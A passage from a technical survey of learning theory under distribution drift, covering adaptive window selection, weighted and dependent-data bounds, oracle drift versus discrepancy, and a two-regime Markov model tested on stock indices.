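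A small difference means that doubling the window adds little drift while reducing the sampling error. A large one cannot be sampling error alone, so some distribution within the last 2r steps must differ from the current one by more than S(r). With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error is within a constant factor of

the minimum over r of [ C/√r + (largest discrepancy between the current step and the last r steps) + C′ √(ln(ln(r + 1)/δ) / r) ],

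where C and C′ depend on the class. This is nearly as good as knowing the best window in advance. The guarantee uses the largest discrepancy within the window, not the sum of the changes from step to step. If the distribution moves back and forth by 0.01 at every step, the changes add up to 10 over 1,000 steps, but the largest discrepancy remains 0.01.

The constant factor can be large. In one example, a single predictor has losses of 0 or 1, and its expected loss rises by 0.00001 per step. At 95% confidence, with standard constants for sampling error, the algorithm keeps doubling until r = 32,768, where the difference between the two averages, about 0.16, first exceeds the threshold of 0.09. The average over the chosen window is then about 0.16 below the current expected loss, roughly four times the error guaranteed for the best window.

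The method also requires independent observations. In a sticky series, a long run of ones looks like a change in the distribution and could make the algorithm stop too early. Raising the threshold to allow for such runs would require a bound on the dependence, which cannot be obtained from a single series without further assumptions.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) gives a later method that also estimates the sampling error from the data. Its bound can be tighter than earlier ones, depending on how complex the drifting distribution is.

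### Weights and dependence together

Brock and Nagler analyze drift, weighting and mixing together. They split the excess risk at the next step into a learning error and a drift error. The learning error is the distance between the fitted predictor and the best predictor for the weighted past. The drift error is the distance between the best predictor for the weighted past and the best predictor for the next step.

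For a class with p parameters, and up to constants, the squared learning error is at most

K p ln n / n_eff + (m p ln n / n_eff)².

Here n_eff is the effective sample size of the weights alone, m is the spacing that blocking requires, and K = 1 + 2(ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …), where ρ(k) is the largest correlation between any function of one example and any function of the example k steps later. The spacing m appears only in the second term, which is negligible once n_eff is large enough.

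This bound improves on earlier ones even for stationary data with equal weights. If β(k) falls like k⁻ʳ with r > 1 and K is finite, the rate improves from n^(−r/(1+r)) to 1/n up to logarithms. With r = 2 and a million observations, that is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants.

The result needs several conditions:

- The loss and the predictors are bounded, and the excess risk grows at least quadratically with distance from the best predictor, as it does for squared loss.
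- If two predictors are close on average at one time, they are also close at every other time. This excludes inputs that move into new territory, as a random walk's do.
- For the fast rate, predictors that are close on average are also close at every single input.

K can be large when the inputs are past values. For a single value of the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, K is 9. If each example contains 32 past values and the next one, examples up to 32 steps apart share data, so ρ(k) = 1 for all those lags and K rises to 73. Dividing 18,000 by 73 gives about 247, close to the 230 examples that blocking retained. The series is unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Least squares with unpredictable errors does not lose effective sample size in this way, so K can greatly overstate the loss.

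For flexible classes, the error shrinks more slowly as n_eff grows. Brock and Nagler obtain a rate of n_eff^(−2/3) for step functions that approximate a one-dimensional function of bounded slope. For neural networks that approximate a function of p inputs with smoothness a, they obtain n_eff^(−2a/(2a+p)). Both rates hold up to logarithmic factors.

They also work out what to do after a sudden break. Estimating a mean from independent observations with variance 1 shows the trade-off exactly. If the mean jumped by J and d observations have arrived since, a window of s ≥ d observations has a mean squared error of

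1/s + J²(1 − d/s)².

With d = 100 new observations, using only the new data gives an error of 0.01. If the jump was 0.3, the best window adds just six old observations and lowers the error by 3%. If it was 0.1, the best window adds 100 old observations and lowers the error to 0.0075. If it was 0.05, the error approaches 0.0025 as the window grows, so the learner should use as much of the past as possible. A break is worth acting on only if it is large compared with the sampling error of the new data.

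The learning bound holds for all weights in the chosen class at once, so it remains valid even if the learner picks the weights after looking at the data. It does not determine which weights to pick, because the drift error depends on the unknown next distribution. Brock and Nagler call the problem "hopeless without further assumptions".

### Following the best predictor

Discrepancy measures the change in the loss of every predictor in the class. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) argues that only the movement of the best predictor should count toward excess risk, and calls the excess risk from this movement "oracle drift".

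Their clearest case is linear regression in which only the noise variance changes. The risk of a coefficient vector b at time t is

Rₜ(b) = σₜ² + (b − b*)ᵀG(b − b*),

where b* is the true coefficient vector and G = E[ZZᵀ] for the input vector Z. A change in σₜ² raises or lowers every predictor's risk equally, so b* remains the best choice and the oracle drift is zero. The discrepancy, however, equals the change in variance. In one of their simulations, the variance rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps. With equal weights on the past, the discrepancy at the end is about 1.7, which would suggest discarding old data. That would be a mistake, because the old observations are the least noisy and deserve more weight than the recent ones.

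The same holds if the input distribution changes and the true relation is linear. If the past inputs vary in every direction, using the full sample gives an excess risk of order p/n. Restricting the discrepancy to predictors close to the best one does not remove either problem.

When the coefficients themselves drift, oracle drift depends on the square of the movement. With exponential weights that reach back about s steps and coefficients that move by at most κk over k steps, the two approaches bound the excess risk by

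p/s + κ²s² (oracle drift) and p/s + κs (discrepancy).

| | Oracle drift | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Best horizon | (p/κ²)^(1/3) | (p/κ)^(1/2) |
| Excess risk | (pκ)^(2/3) | (pκ)^(1/2) |
| Horizon for p = 1, κ = 0.00001 | 2,154 | 316 |
| Excess risk for the same values | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The exponent 2/3 agrees with the cube-root rate because the excess risk under squared loss is the square of the coefficient error.

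These results assume squared loss, bounded data, mixing, and target inputs that vary in every direction. They bound excess risk, not the loss itself, so estimating how large the next error will be still requires accounting for changes in the noise, which discrepancy reflects. Brock and Nagler also leave open how to choose the weights from data.

### Switching between two regimes

A structured model of change can replace a limit on its speed. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, assumes that a two-state Markov chain switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime, each with its own fixed distribution. Let π be the share of crisis data in training, p₀₁ the probability that a calm step is followed by a crisis, and p₁₀ the probability of the reverse. If the current regime is calm, the risk at the next step differs from the training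 mixture's risk by exactly

(p₀₁ − π)(R_crisis(h) − R_calm(h)).

The gap disappears if the training mixture matches the next step's probabilities, or if the predictor does equally well in both regimes. Poudel's bound for classification adds a penalty of |p₀₁ − π|(d + λ) to a blocking bound. The term d measures how well the class can tell the regimes apart from their inputs, and λ is the smallest total of calm and crisis risk that any single predictor achieves. The effective sample size is at least

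n(p₀₁ + p₁₀) / (ln(nC) + 2),

where C is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime.

The guaranteed effective sample size can be very small when regimes last a long time. Suppose a crisis starts with probability 1% per day and ends with probability 4% per day, so that crises take up 20% of the time. Eight years of trading, about 2,000 days, then have a guaranteed effective sample size of about 9. The sampling term at 95% confidence is 1.4 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is vacuous.

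The regime chain is stationary, although Poudel presents the result as a bound under distribution shift. For an ordinary historical sample, the gap is the difference between conditional and population risk. Poudel assumes that p₀₁ + p₁₀ ≤ 1, so the long-run crisis share p₀₁/(p₀₁ + p₁₀) is at least p₀₁. When the present is calm, a crisis is therefore no more likely at the next step than in the training data. In the example, the probability is 1% instead of 20%. If crises are harder to predict, the next step's risk is then lower than the training average, but the bound still adds the absolute value of the difference as a penalty.

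The penalty matters more if the training data come only from calm periods. Poudel proves that the worst-case excess risk of a deterministic learner is then at least p₀₁d for every sample size, because the learner cannot tell from calm data how labels behave in a crisis. If the crisis inputs never occur in calm periods, guessing their labels at random halves the worst-case loss.

Poudel tested the penalty on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, with 84 pairs of training and test periods. When the penalty used the crisis share of the test period, its rank correlation with the size of the gap was 0.73. Much of this correlation is built in, because the gap is the difference in crisis share multiplied by the difference in risk, and the penalty is the same difference in crisis share multiplied by an estimate of d that stayed close to 0.93. When Poudel computed the penalty from training data alone,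 the correlation fell to 0.08 and was not statistically significant. The high value of d is also expected, because the regime labels came from a model of returns and volatility, and the inputs included both. Crises are easy to recognize from such data, but the training data did not predict how much of the next two years would be spent in one.
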